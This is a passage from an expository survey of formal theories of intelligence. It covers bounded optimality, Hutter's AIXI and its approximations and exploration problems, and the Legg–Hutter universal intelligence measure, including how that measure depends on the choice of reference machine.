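The learning can also fail outright. If each rule misses its target with probability δ and each estimate with probability δ_q, the limit holds with probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ_q), where m is the number of rules in the best program. With three rules and a 1% chance of each kind of failure, that probability is more than 94%. For suitable kinds of rules, the number of examples needed grows only moderately as the required accuracy increases.

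The theorem shows that a designer can get close to the best program without knowing the best rules in advance. However, it assumes that the learning happens outside the agent and that the running times and the distribution of deadlines are already known.

### Allowing for a faster machine

The best program can change after a small upgrade to the machine. In the earlier example, rule 2 is the best choice when the deadline is exactly 6 seconds. On a machine 20% faster, rule 3 takes 5.8 seconds and becomes the best choice. If researchers had to redo their analysis for every new processor, they would get few general results.

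Computer scientists avoid this problem when they analyse ordinary algorithms by ignoring constant factors. They care whether the time needed to sort n items grows like n² or n log n, but not whether one version runs twice as fast as another. Russell and Subramanian define asymptotic bounded optimality in the same spirit. A program l meets this standard if there is some fixed number k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments,

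V\*(l on a machine k times faster) ≥ V\*(l′ on the original machine)

for every rival program l′. V\* is a program's value in the worst environment of a given complexity. A program that meets this standard is on the right lines and needs only better hardware to match any competitor. An ordinary algorithm with the best possible growth rate is a special case. The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time, because these programs decide for themselves how long to think.

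The looser standard also allows "universal" programs, which work well whatever the time pressure. Such a program first runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and so on. With the three rules above, it would run nothing, then rule 1, then rule 1 again, then rule 3.

On the original machine, with a random deadline within 10 seconds, this universal program would score 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the best program. On a machine four times faster, it finishes rule 3 after 2.75 seconds and scores 0.55. The best program for the faster machine would score 0.58, so not knowing the deadline in advance lowers the score by only 0.03 in this case.

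The factor of four comes from doubling the deadline at each stage. Suppose a rival finishes after t seconds. The universal program has to run a stage with a deadline of at least t, and that deadline might be almost 2t if t falls just after one of the earlier deadlines. The earlier stages together take about as long as this one, so the total is less than 4t. If the stages are themselves only asymptotically bounded-optimal, the machine has to be faster still, by the largest speed-up that any stage needs.

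A universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If there is a signal at the deadline, the program can stop then. If delay lowers the value of the result at a steady rate, the designer has to specify a level of quality at which the program should stop and act. Russell and Subramanian call this an aspiration level, which makes Simon's satisficing part of a program with a proven guarantee.

In the mail-sorting simulation, a universal program on a machine four times faster had higher throughput and accuracy than the tailor-made programs on the original machine, for every pattern of arrivals tested. This advantage depends on the extra speed and would mean much less if the program needed a machine a million times faster. Russell and Subramanian say they would be satisfied only if the speedup factor k were not enormous.

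### People as bounded-optimal agents

Psychologists have also used bounded optimality to study people. In experiments that began in the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people systematically violate the rules of probability and expected utility, and so fall short of perfect rationality. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, instead apply Russell and Subramanian's standard to human behaviour. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, take a similar approach, assuming that the mind makes the best use of its limited time and computing power.

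Suppose someone estimates a number by starting from a first guess and adjusting it. The guess is 32 too low, and each adjustment halves the remaining error. If the person loses 1 point for each unit of error and 3 points for each adjustment, the first three adjustments are worthwhile because they remove 16, 8 and 4 units of error. The next would remove only 2, so the person should stop with an estimate that is still 4 too low. A psychologist who saw many such estimates would find a consistent bias toward the first guess, even though each person had thought for the right amount of time.

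Lieder and Griffiths value this approach partly because it narrows the range of explanations. Infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any given behaviour. Saying that people's rationality is "bounded" rules out few of them, while requiring the mechanism to make the best use of specific resources rules out far more. Similarly, after finding biases in how animals forage, some ecologists stopped looking for optimal behaviour and began looking for decision mechanisms that work well across many environments.

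A researcher who is free to invent the limits can make almost any mistake look optimal. Russell acknowledges that reinterpreting human errors in this way depends on making enough assumptions. The approach is more convincing when the limits come from independent measurements, and Lieder and Griffiths want to combine rational models with what psychologists have learned about the mind's basic operations. *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths, 2026) covers the approach at book length.

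The main benefit of bounded optimality as a definition of intelligence is that it better matches common usage. It would be strange to define intelligence in a way that people constantly fail to meet, and bounded optimality can count some of their errors as the product of a good program on slow hardware. However, Russell does not claim that the human brain runs the best possible program, and he thinks many human habits are accidents of evolution.

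### Whether anyone can find the best program

An obvious objection is that finding the best program among 2^(2²⁶) candidates looks even harder than computing the best action, which already takes too long. Russell and Subramanian joke that they are "not yet ready to announce" the best chess program for their eight-megabyte computer.

Their answer is that a metalevel rational agent has to optimise its computations during every decision, whereas a designer looks for a bounded-optimal program before the agent starts work. The designer's search therefore takes none of the agent's computing time. Even if the designer has no hope of finding the best program, that program exists and the machine could run it. This is what Lieder and Griffiths mean when they call the standard attainable by definition.

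For some restricted problems, the search is also quite easy. Russell and Subramanian proved that a designer can always arrange the rules from lowest to highest quality without losing anything. The mail sorter's 40 networks then allow 2⁴⁰ possible sequences, or about a trillion, but a method that builds up the best sequence step by step needs only on the order of a million operations. But John Binder showed that some patterns of deadlines can force an exponential amount of work on any algorithm that can learn about the pattern only by looking up one time after another.

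Russell and Subramanian concede that they dealt only with very simple agents and that strict bounded optimality is probably difficult to achieve in general. They expect the best programs to have rather arcane details and to emerge largely from learning. They therefore expect researchers to study how quickly designs approach the optimum more than the optimum itself.

A program that learns as it works does part of the search itself instead of leaving it all to the designer. The definition can cover this case, because the designer can compare whole learning programs and count their learning time against them. But Russell and Subramanian point out that a small program in a complex world may never settle into a stable form, and may have to keep rewriting itself as its current version becomes obsolete.

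The objection therefore does little to weaken bounded optimality as a definition, which requires only that a best program exists, but it is more serious for bounded optimality as a guide to building AI. Russell defended the idea again in a 1997 article, updated in 2016, arguing that it is closer than perfect rationality to the informal notion of intelligence and that it narrows the gap between theory and practice. The mail sorter is a small example, since the theory led to a better program for the same machine. But for chess, and for most of what people want from AI, a designer can show that one program is better than another but cannot know how far either is from the best.

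## Hutter: the best agent for every computable environment

Russell looks for the best program a particular machine can run, whereas Hutter starts by assuming unlimited computing power. He asks what an ideal agent would do if it knew only that a computer program could generate its environment, and then how a real machine might approximate that agent. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, justifies this order by arguing that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because nobody has stated exactly what problem the driver has to solve. He offers his ideal agent, AIXI, as a way of stating such problems exactly.

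Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 and developed it in a 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, and in a 2024 textbook with David Quarel and Elliot Catt. AIXI combines decision theory, which specifies how an agent should act when it knows the relevant probabilities, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s, which supplies probabilities when the agent doesn't know them.

The assumption that the environment is computable is less restrictive than it sounds. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a computer could in principle simulate every physical process, as most researchers accept, the assumption covers every environment that could physically exist.

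### Actions, percepts and rewards

AIXI's history contains actions (a), observations (o) and rewards (r), as in Legg and Hutter's notation, but each cycle starts with the agent's action. Before cycle k, the history is

a₁o₁r₁ a₂o₂r₂ … aₖ₋₁oₖ₋₁rₖ₋₁

The agent's only goal is to collect as much reward as possible over a lifetime of m cycles. Because the reward is part of the percept, the agent has to learn what earns reward the same way it learns everything else about its environment. Hutter expected people to provide the rewards, so that they could teach the agent what they wanted. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to other continuous utility functions, which need not involve reward.

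The agent has to consider the total reward, not just the next one. Suppose it earns 1 for the move that wins a game of chess and 0 for every other move. If it considered only the next reward, it would have no reason to prefer one opening move to another.

If the agent knew the true probability of every percept after every history, it could find the best policy by calculation alone. Hutter calls the agent that does this AIμ, where μ stands for the true probabilities. AIXI chooses its actions by the same rule, but uses the universal prior in place of μ, which it doesn't know.

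### Simplicity as program length

The universal prior depends on a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes a universal computer U print x:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short program can print "1" a million times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because no program much shorter than the record can print it. Changing the universal computer used as the reference machine changes K by at most a constant, but the choice can still greatly affect an agent.

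To get from complexity to probability, imagine writing U's program by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular 5-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻⁵, or 1 in 32, and a particular 8-bit program with probability 2⁻⁸, or 1 in 256. The universal prior of x is the probability that a program written in this way produces output beginning with x:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

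No valid program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. Hutter presents the formula as a compromise between two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the evidence, and Occam's razor favours the simplest. The universal prior keeps them all but gives the simpler ones more weight.

An agent also needs hypotheses about how the environment will respond to its actions. In AIXI, each hypothesis is a program q that reads the agent's actions and outputs percepts, and its weight is 2^(−ℓ(q)). A percept may depend on past actions but not on future ones. Each program is deterministic, but together they can represent chance. For example, many programs together represent an environment that tosses coins, each with a different series of results built in.

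AIXI learns by discarding programs that would have responded to its actions with different percepts from the ones it received. The remaining programs keep their original weights, so each one's share of the total grows as others are discarded. This is Bayes' rule for hypotheses that make definite predictions.

### The AIXI equation

In cycle k, AIXI chooses the action

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(oₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

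The brackets after each "max" and "Σ" show what that operator ranges over. The final sum covers every program q that outputs exactly the percepts o₁r₁…oₘrₘ when given the actions a₁…aₘ.

The equation is easiest to read from right to left. The sum over q is the weight of one possible sequence of actions and percepts, from the first cycle to the last. Everything before cycle k has already happened, so programs inconsistent with those cycles contribute nothing. The bracketed sum [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the reward that the agent would collect in that sequence from cycle k onward.

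The remaining symbols combine these possible lives into a plan. The equation adds up the rewards for all possible percepts, weighted by how likely they are, because the agent doesn't control them, and takes the maximum over actions, which the agent chooses. Maximum and sum alternate because a later action can depend on percepts that arrive before it. The "argmax" at the front returns the best action for the current cycle instead of the reward it leads to. The equation doesn't need to divide by the total weight of the surviving programs, because this would scale the result for every action equally.

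Suppose only two programs have survived, one 5 bits long and the other 8, and one cycle remains. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/256, so the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the shorter program. The agent can choose action a or action b.

| | Reward if the 5-bit program is correct | Reward if the 8-bit program is correct | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action a | 0.5 | 0 | 8/9 × 0.5 = 0.44 |
| Action b | 0 | 1 | 1/9 × 1 = 0.11 |

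The agent chooses a. If it had more cycles left and a gave no reward, that result would contradict the 5-bit program, and the agent would switch to b. The chance to learn doesn't change its first choice, however many cycles remain, because either action would reveal which program is correct.

### What Hutter could prove

The most impressive results concern prediction. If the shortest program for an infinite binary sequence is 100 bits long, the universal prior gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Whenever the prior gives the correct next digit a probability of ½ or less, the probability of the sequence so far falls by at least half. This can happen at most 100 times, and after the last time the prior always gives the correct digit a probability above ½.

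Solomonoff proved a similar result for sequences that involve chance. If the true probabilities μ are computable, the expected squared errors in the predicted probabilities sum to at most about ½ ln 2 × K(μ) over all time. If K(μ) is 100, this bound is about 35. An infinite series of squared errors can have a finite sum only if the errors shrink towards zero, so the predictions converge on the true probabilities.

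Hutter showed that AIXI's predictions converge too, but only for the actions it takes. In theory, an agent could predict the results of its own actions perfectly and never learn that different actions would bring twice the reward.

Even an agent that keeps trying new things can take far longer to learn than a predictor. Hutter imagines an environment in which one complicated action earns a reward and all the others earn nothing. With 2²⁰ possible actions, describing the right one takes about 20 bits, but finding it can take about a million attempts. No agent can avoid this, because each failed attempt rules out only one action.

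Some mistakes are also irreversible. In Hutter's "heaven and hell" example, the agent's first action determines whether it receives a reward of 1 forever or 0 forever, and it cannot know in advance which action leads to which. Whatever it chooses, it will receive 0 forever in one of the two possible environments. An agent is "self-optimising" if its average reward approaches what an agent that knew the environment would earn. The example shows that no agent can be self-optimising in every computable environment.

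Hutter proved a more limited result in 2002, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. If some policy is self-optimising for a restricted class of environments, then so is the policy of an AIXI-like agent whose prior covers only that class. Classes with such a policy include prediction tasks, repeated games and "bandit" problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. The result is strong, but it applies to a different agent for each class and not to AIXI itself.

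Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But this doesn't distinguish AIXI from other agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy, even one that does nothing, is Pareto optimal across all computable environments. To compare a policy with a rival, they find a history after which the two act differently. They then construct an environment that produces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that follows the policy and 0 forever to an agent that follows the rival. The rival does worse in this environment, so it can't be at least as good in every environment.

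By definition, AIXI also earns the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI is optimal in precisely this sense, and note that this does not make it the best agent in each environment. Hutter compares this with bandit problems, where many statisticians accept a strategy as optimal because it maximises expected reward under a reasonable prior. The argument therefore depends on how well the choice of the universal prior can be justified.

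In 2003 Hutter's main claim was that he expected AIXI to prove universally optimal. He conceded in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) that the results were not strong enough to remove all doubt. By 2015 he and Leike had concluded that no optimality result for AIXI was both nontrivial and independent of the reference machine.

### Why AIXI may not explore enough

AIXI has no separate instruction to explore. Like the agent in the tiger problem, it gathers information only when doing so raises its expected reward. This avoids pointless exploration, but it can leave the agent permanently mistaken.

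Suppose that, in the two-program example, action a now pays 0.5 whichever program is correct, so choosing it no longer provides any information. Action b still pays 1 if the 8-bit program is correct and nothing if the 5-bit program is. An agent that tries b once will therefore know which program is correct and can choose the better action from then on. Suppose also that the agent lives forever but discounts the future, so that a reward n cycles away counts for γⁿ times as much as an immediate one. The table gives the value of each plan, scaled so that receiving 0.5 forever is worth 0.5.

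| What happens if the agent tries b and the 5-bit program is correct | Always choosing a | Trying b, with γ = 0.8 | Trying b, with γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It loses one reward | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| It never receives a reward again | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

In the top row, the patient agent tries b and the impatient one doesn't. The threshold is γ = 0.875. If the 8-bit program is correct, the impatient agent receives 0.5 per cycle forever when it could have received 1. It will never discover its mistake, because action a gives the same reward under both programs, so its percepts never contradict the 5-bit program.

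In the bottom row, patience doesn't help, because the agent thinks b is probably a trap and the only way to find out is to risk falling into it.

Leike and Hutter used this kind of fear to construct a "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy, they choose a reference machine that gives high weight to a world where any departure from the policy brings zero reward forever. As long as the agent follows the policy, this world looks just like an ordinary one, so the evidence never counts against it. The agent will follow the policy whenever it expects to earn more than a set threshold by doing so, such as 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, if the policy predicts only every third digit of a sequence correctly, the agent will do the same, although it would do better by tossing a coin.

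Leike and Hutter call the reference machine behind the dogmatic prior unnatural, but the underlying problem is more general. An agent that discounts the future has to collect reward early, when it still relies heavily on its prior, and may never explore enough to correct that prior. Laurent Orseau had already proved that, in some computable environments, AIXI does not approach the best possible behaviour even in the long run.

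### Agents that explore more

One remedy is for the agent to sometimes act on hypotheses it considers unlikely. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, studied an agent that picks an environment at random, with a probability equal to that environment's current share of the weight. The agent follows the best policy for that environment until discounting makes later rewards negligible, then picks again.

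In the example, this agent picks the 8-bit program one time in nine. When it does, it tries b and learns which program is correct, usually after a handful of picks. Leike and colleagues proved that, in any environment the agent considers possible, the expected gap between its value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero. The agent may still make infinitely many bad mistakes, but they become rarer over time.

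The agent's regret is the total reward it loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. If the environment always allows recovery from mistakes and the discounting meets some mild conditions, the average regret per cycle also falls to zero.

The guarantee is much less comforting when there are traps. If b ends all reward forever, the sampling agent will almost certainly try it eventually, whereas AIXI would stay with a and keep earning 0.5. Once the sampling agent has tried b, no action earns any reward, so whatever it does is technically optimal. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this and note that such an agent has to explore every trap because any of them might contain treasure.

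Sampling can be wasteful even without traps. Suppose there are 101 slot machines. One always pays 0.99, and exactly one of the other 100 pays 1, but the agent doesn't know which. Over 100 cycles, an agent that maximises expected reward plays only the safe machine and loses 1 point compared with perfect play. The sampling agent tries the uncertain machines one after another and loses about 50.

Another design, Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, has periods in which it seeks as much information as possible. Leike and Hutter object that this forces it to take actions it knows are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. The choice between AIXI and agents that explore more therefore depends on how easily an agent can recover from mistakes in its environment, which it does not know at the start.

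*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents AIQI, an agent that predicts how much reward will follow each available action, without modeling the environment or planning ahead. It makes these predictions with a weighted mixture of many possible predictors and chooses the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small fixed probability it acts at random. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI's shortfall from the best possible value eventually settles at or below ε, which a designer can make as small as desired. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can guarantee this for every computable environment if ε is less than ¼.

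Kim and Lee's proof requires the mixture to contain the correct predictor from the start. This is hard to satisfy because future reward depends on the agent's own future behaviour, which depends on the mixture. They can satisfy it with a theoretical device, the "reflective oracle". Their result therefore shows that a universal agent doesn't need an explicit model of the world, but it doesn't make such an agent practical to build.

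### Why no computer can run AIXI

Hutter deliberately separates how much experience an agent needs from how much computation it needs. In his example, an agent has an encrypted message and the public key. The key determines the secret prime factors that unlock the message, so the agent needs almost no further information to read it. A real computer could take impractically long to find those factors, but AIXI's performance depends only on how many times it interacts with its environment.

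AIXI is uncomputable because its definition ignores the limits of computation. Choosing an action requires determining which programs fit the history. Some programs will run forever without producing the next percept, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. The same difficulty prevents anyone from computing Kolmogorov complexity exactly. A search can keep finding shorter programs for a string, but it can't always establish that it has found the shortest.

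Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that AIXI in its standard form is not limit computable. Limit computability is a weaker requirement than computability. A computer must be able to produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, but nobody has to be able to tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal meant to guide practical research should meet this requirement.

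Leike and Hutter give two reasons. First, if two actions are exactly equally good, the estimates of their values may keep overtaking each other, so the preferred action never settles. Second, some programs stop producing percepts, and Hutter's original definition of value for an unlimited future counts only histories that continue forever, which is harder to check. They avoid the first problem by accepting any action whose value is within ε of the best, and the second by defining value one step at a time instead. The resulting agent is limit computable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) also provides a limit-computable version of BayesExp.

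AIXI is uncomputable, so it falls outside the class of environments it considers and can't represent itself or another AIXI as part of the world. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) try to solve this problem with agents that predict their own actions.

### AIXItl and its cost

Hutter's own computable version, AIXItl, searches for the best agent program with length at most l and computing time per cycle at most t. Each candidate must output an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn.

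A program could win such a contest by overestimating its own reward, so AIXItl accepts only programs that provably never do so. Before its first action, it generates every possible proof up to a chosen length and keeps the programs proven to meet this condition. In each cycle, it runs all of them for up to t steps and takes the action from the program with the highest estimate, which can be a different program each time.

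Hutter proved that AIXItl's reward estimates are at least as high as those of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. The comparison uses these estimates rather than the rewards the programs would really earn, so a program that acts brilliantly but can't justify its choices gets no credit. Hutter doubts that good decisions are ever completely separate from good justifications, but concedes that turning a justification into a provable estimate might take unreasonably long.

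Each cycle takes about t × 2ˡ steps. If l is only 100 bits, which is about a dozen characters of text, and t is a million steps, choosing each action would take about 10³⁶ steps. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would need roughly 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe. The initial search through proofs would usually take even longer, since a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program.

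AIXItl also does not meet Russell's standard of bounded optimality. A machine fast enough to run it could instead run programs that use far more than t steps per cycle, and Hutter's theorem does not show that AIXItl would outperform those.

Researchers have since looked for approximations that need less computation, including some that sample possible futures instead of examining them all. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, suggest that one can view training a large model to predict varied data as a limited form of universal prediction, to which designers could add planning. They call the arguments for this view incomplete and acknowledge that Hutter's theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

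## Legg and Hutter: scoring intelligence across environments

AIXI earns the highest expected reward averaged across all computable environments, with each environment weighted by the universal prior. In principle, one can calculate the same average for any other agent. In 2007, Legg and Hutter proposed this average as a measure of an agent's intelligence and called it universal intelligence.

### From seventy definitions to one sentence

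Legg and Hutter collected about seventy informal definitions of intelligence, mostly from psychologists and AI researchers. In *Universal Intelligence* they highlight ten from psychologists that take a similar view. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, wrote of "adapting oneself to circumstances". W. F. Dearborn described intelligence as the capacity "to learn or to profit by experience".

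These definitions describe an individual dealing with an outside world. Success or profit implies a goal, and the emphasis on learning implies that the individual doesn't fully know that world in advance. Legg and Hutter condense this into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

Other definitions list abilities such as reasoning and planning. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities, because it is hard to specify which ones an agent will need. They reject Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking" because it would require defining abstract thinking. They also object to the mention of limited resources in Wang's definition.

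Some researchers define intelligence differently. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) discusses the work of François Chollet, who defines it as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) leaves out goals and measures the computational capacity that makes achieving them possible. Legg and Hutter accept that an agent without goals might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but say nobody could observe its intelligence.

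### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

The set E formalises the "wide range of environments" and contains every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect in environment μ, and represents its ability to achieve goals. Only the rewards define the goals, so if an environment rewards winning at chess, the goal there is to win at chess.

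K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest description of the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The weights have to be unequal because equal positive weights for infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think intelligent agents favour simple explanations. When an IQ test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the first four numbers equally well and gives 58.

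A complex environment can be easy, since it might give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity because the agent has to guess which one it is in, and they want the measure to score agents higher for guessing simple ones first.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the idea of judging decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for this weighting. The IQ question shows only that people who write tests prefer simple rules, not that an agent will usually face simple environments.

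### Why rewards need a limit

Suppose one agent earns a reward of 0.9 in every cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but the second catches up at cycle 640 and then pulls ahead. If both agents live forever, both totals are infinite, so we can't rank them by total reward.

Discounting future rewards would make the totals finite, but it requires choosing a discount rate. At a rate of 0.95 per cycle, an agent looks only about 20 cycles ahead, and whatever rate is chosen, some task requires looking further. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition without adjustable settings, so they require each environment to limit its total reward to 1. The environment then sets the balance between early and late rewards.

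The limit also prevents large rewards from overriding the weights. Without it, an environment of complexity 10 that gave a total reward of 1,000 could add 0.98 to an agent's score, almost eight times as much as a perfect result in an environment of complexity 3 with a maximum reward of 1. The limit keeps every agent's score between 0 and 1.

### A specialist and a generalist

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10. A specialist earns the full reward in the simplest one and nothing in the other two, while a generalist earns 0.6 in each.

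| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward × weight | Generalist's reward × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 1 × 0.125 = 0.125 | 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.075 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.6 × 0.03125 = 0.019 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0 | 0.6 × 0.00098 = 0.0006 |
| Total | 0.157 | 0.125 | 0.094 |

The specialist scores higher because the simplest environment has about 80% of the total weight. The generalist would have to earn almost 0.8 in every environment to match the specialist's score. An agent that was perfect in the two more complex environments but earned nothing in the simplest would score only 0.032.

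Breadth raises an agent's score only through the weights of the environments the agent can handle. Adding two environments of complexity 5 would put the generalist ahead, 0.132 to 0.125. The full measure includes infinitely many more environments, so breadth matters more there than in this example, though how much more depends on how many of them have short descriptions.

Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, to score very low. It plays only chess, and the rules of chess take many bits to describe. A program that did only one very simple thing could score higher.

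They also compare several basic learners. The first keeps a table of the average reward that followed each pair of observation and action, and usually picks the action with the highest average. It should beat an agent that acts at random, but it fails in an environment that rewards the agent only for taking a different action from last time. A second learner, which keeps statistics on the last two steps, can learn to alternate.

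Both learners fail in an environment modeled on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward, climbing earns nothing, and sliding down earns a larger reward one cycle later. Climbing and then sliding earns about five times as much as resting for two cycles, but only an agent that plans two steps ahead will choose to climb. Legg and Hutter argue that each improvement generally raises the score. They concede that more complicated agents are usually hard to rank, and that they don't know whether a human would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms.

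### Changing the reference machine

The complexity of an environment depends on the reference machine used to measure it. Suppose a second machine needs 5 bits to describe the first environment and 3 bits for the second. The specialist's score falls from 0.125 to 0.031 while the generalist's stays at 0.094, so a two-bit difference reverses their ranking.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that switching to a different machine could change which agent counts as more intelligent. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. In *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2011) showed that the measure is unbiased only with some constraint on the choice of machine.

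In 2015, Leike and Hutter showed how much the choice of reference machine can affect scores when it is unconstrained. They used a slightly different version of the measure, which discounts rewards and covers a somewhat larger class of environments. In one construction, they adapted the "heaven and hell" example so that AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other leads to heaven, then chose a reference machine that gives this environment 99% of the weight. AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

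The same thing can happen with an ordinary measure if AIXI has a dogmatic prior, which makes it copy a chosen policy. If that policy is designed to earn as little reward as possible, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, with a suitable choice of reference machine, a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Their "indifference prior" goes further. It assumes the agent has a fixed lifetime of m cycles. Every program on the reference machine begins with m extra bits, one per cycle, and the machine reverses the agent's action in each cycle whose bit is 1. All patterns of reversals are equally likely, so the agent's choices don't change what it should expect, and every policy has the same score.

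Leike and Hutter's proof that every policy is Pareto optimal also implies that if two agents would act differently after some history they could both reach, no ranking of them holds on every reference machine. One environment rewards the first agent's choice and another rewards the second's, and a reference machine can give either environment nearly all the weight.

### Is there a natural machine?

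A natural response is to rule out contrived machines, but it is hard to find a general rule for doing so. The indifference prior is an easy case, because its machine has no program shorter than the agent's whole lifetime. For the general case, Markus Müller tried to give each machine a probability based on how easily other machines can simulate it. He hoped these probabilities would settle on a stable distribution, but Leike and Hutter report that none exists.

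Another proposal is to accept only machines whose programs can be translated to and from those of some ordinary machine by a short program. This may not exclude the dogmatic prior. If AIXI follows the dogma whenever it expects to earn more than 0.01, the bad machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. Translating in the other direction requires a description of the policy, which is short if the policy is to do nothing. Someone also still has to choose the ordinary machine.

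*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that researchers agree on a "Schelling point", a machine that everyone would expect everyone else to choose. People could still write programs in their preferred languages, with the translation counted as part of their background knowledge. A shared machine would let researchers compare results, but make the scores a matter of convention. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes a different approach by Peter Sunehag and Hutter, who started from one reference machine and constructed a better one, on which programs with high utility are short. Their result still depends on the first machine and on what counts as useful.

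### Do the differences wash out?

Researchers who use Kolmogorov complexity often reply that the choice of machine hardly matters. *Realism about the external world* (2026) gives their two reasons: the probabilities that two machines assign to the same data differ by at most a fixed factor, and the researchers prove only theorems that hold for every machine.

This is a good answer for prediction. If a 100-bit program translates between two machines, switching raises the limit on wrong predictions by at most 100, however long the sequence, so the extra mistakes matter less as the data grows.

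The answer is much weaker for intelligence scores. The same 100 bits could change a score by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, which rules out very little on a scale from 0 to 1. The score also counts reward from the first cycle, before the agent has any data. Even a long life of experience may never correct a dogmatic prior.

### A standard nobody can apply exactly

One can also defend the measure as an ideal, even though nobody can calculate it exactly because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter compare the measure with the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. No test can check for every regularity, but if mathematicians defined randomness by a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

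The comparison is a good defence against the complaint that the measure is uncomputable. It doesn't justify the measure's dependence on a reference machine, because changing the universal machine can change how agents rank but not which infinite sequences count as random.

Leike and Hutter still allow that AIXI may serve as a "gold standard" for AI, but only relative to a chosen reference machine. Genewein and colleagues use the measure loosely, picturing a continuum of intelligence with AIXI at the far end. This lets them discuss systems beyond human level without setting exact thresholds. They don't need to calculate a score, so the problem of choosing a reference machine matters little here.

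It matters more to anyone who wants to rank real systems. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) starts from Legg and Hutter's formula but replaces the environments with a finite list of tasks, each weighted for difficulty. Someone then has to choose the tasks and weights. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that definitions of general AI often present choices about values as technical ones, which could easily happen when choosing weights. Legg has since co-written a less ambitious proposal, *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), which sorts systems into levels of performance, generality and autonomy.

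### Environments as voters

A different challenge comes from voting theory. Samuel Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* treats each environment as a voter that ranks agents by the reward they earn in it. The problem is then to combine these rankings into one. In the example below, each agent comes first in one environment.

| Environment's complexity | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
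| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A beats B in two of the three environments, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

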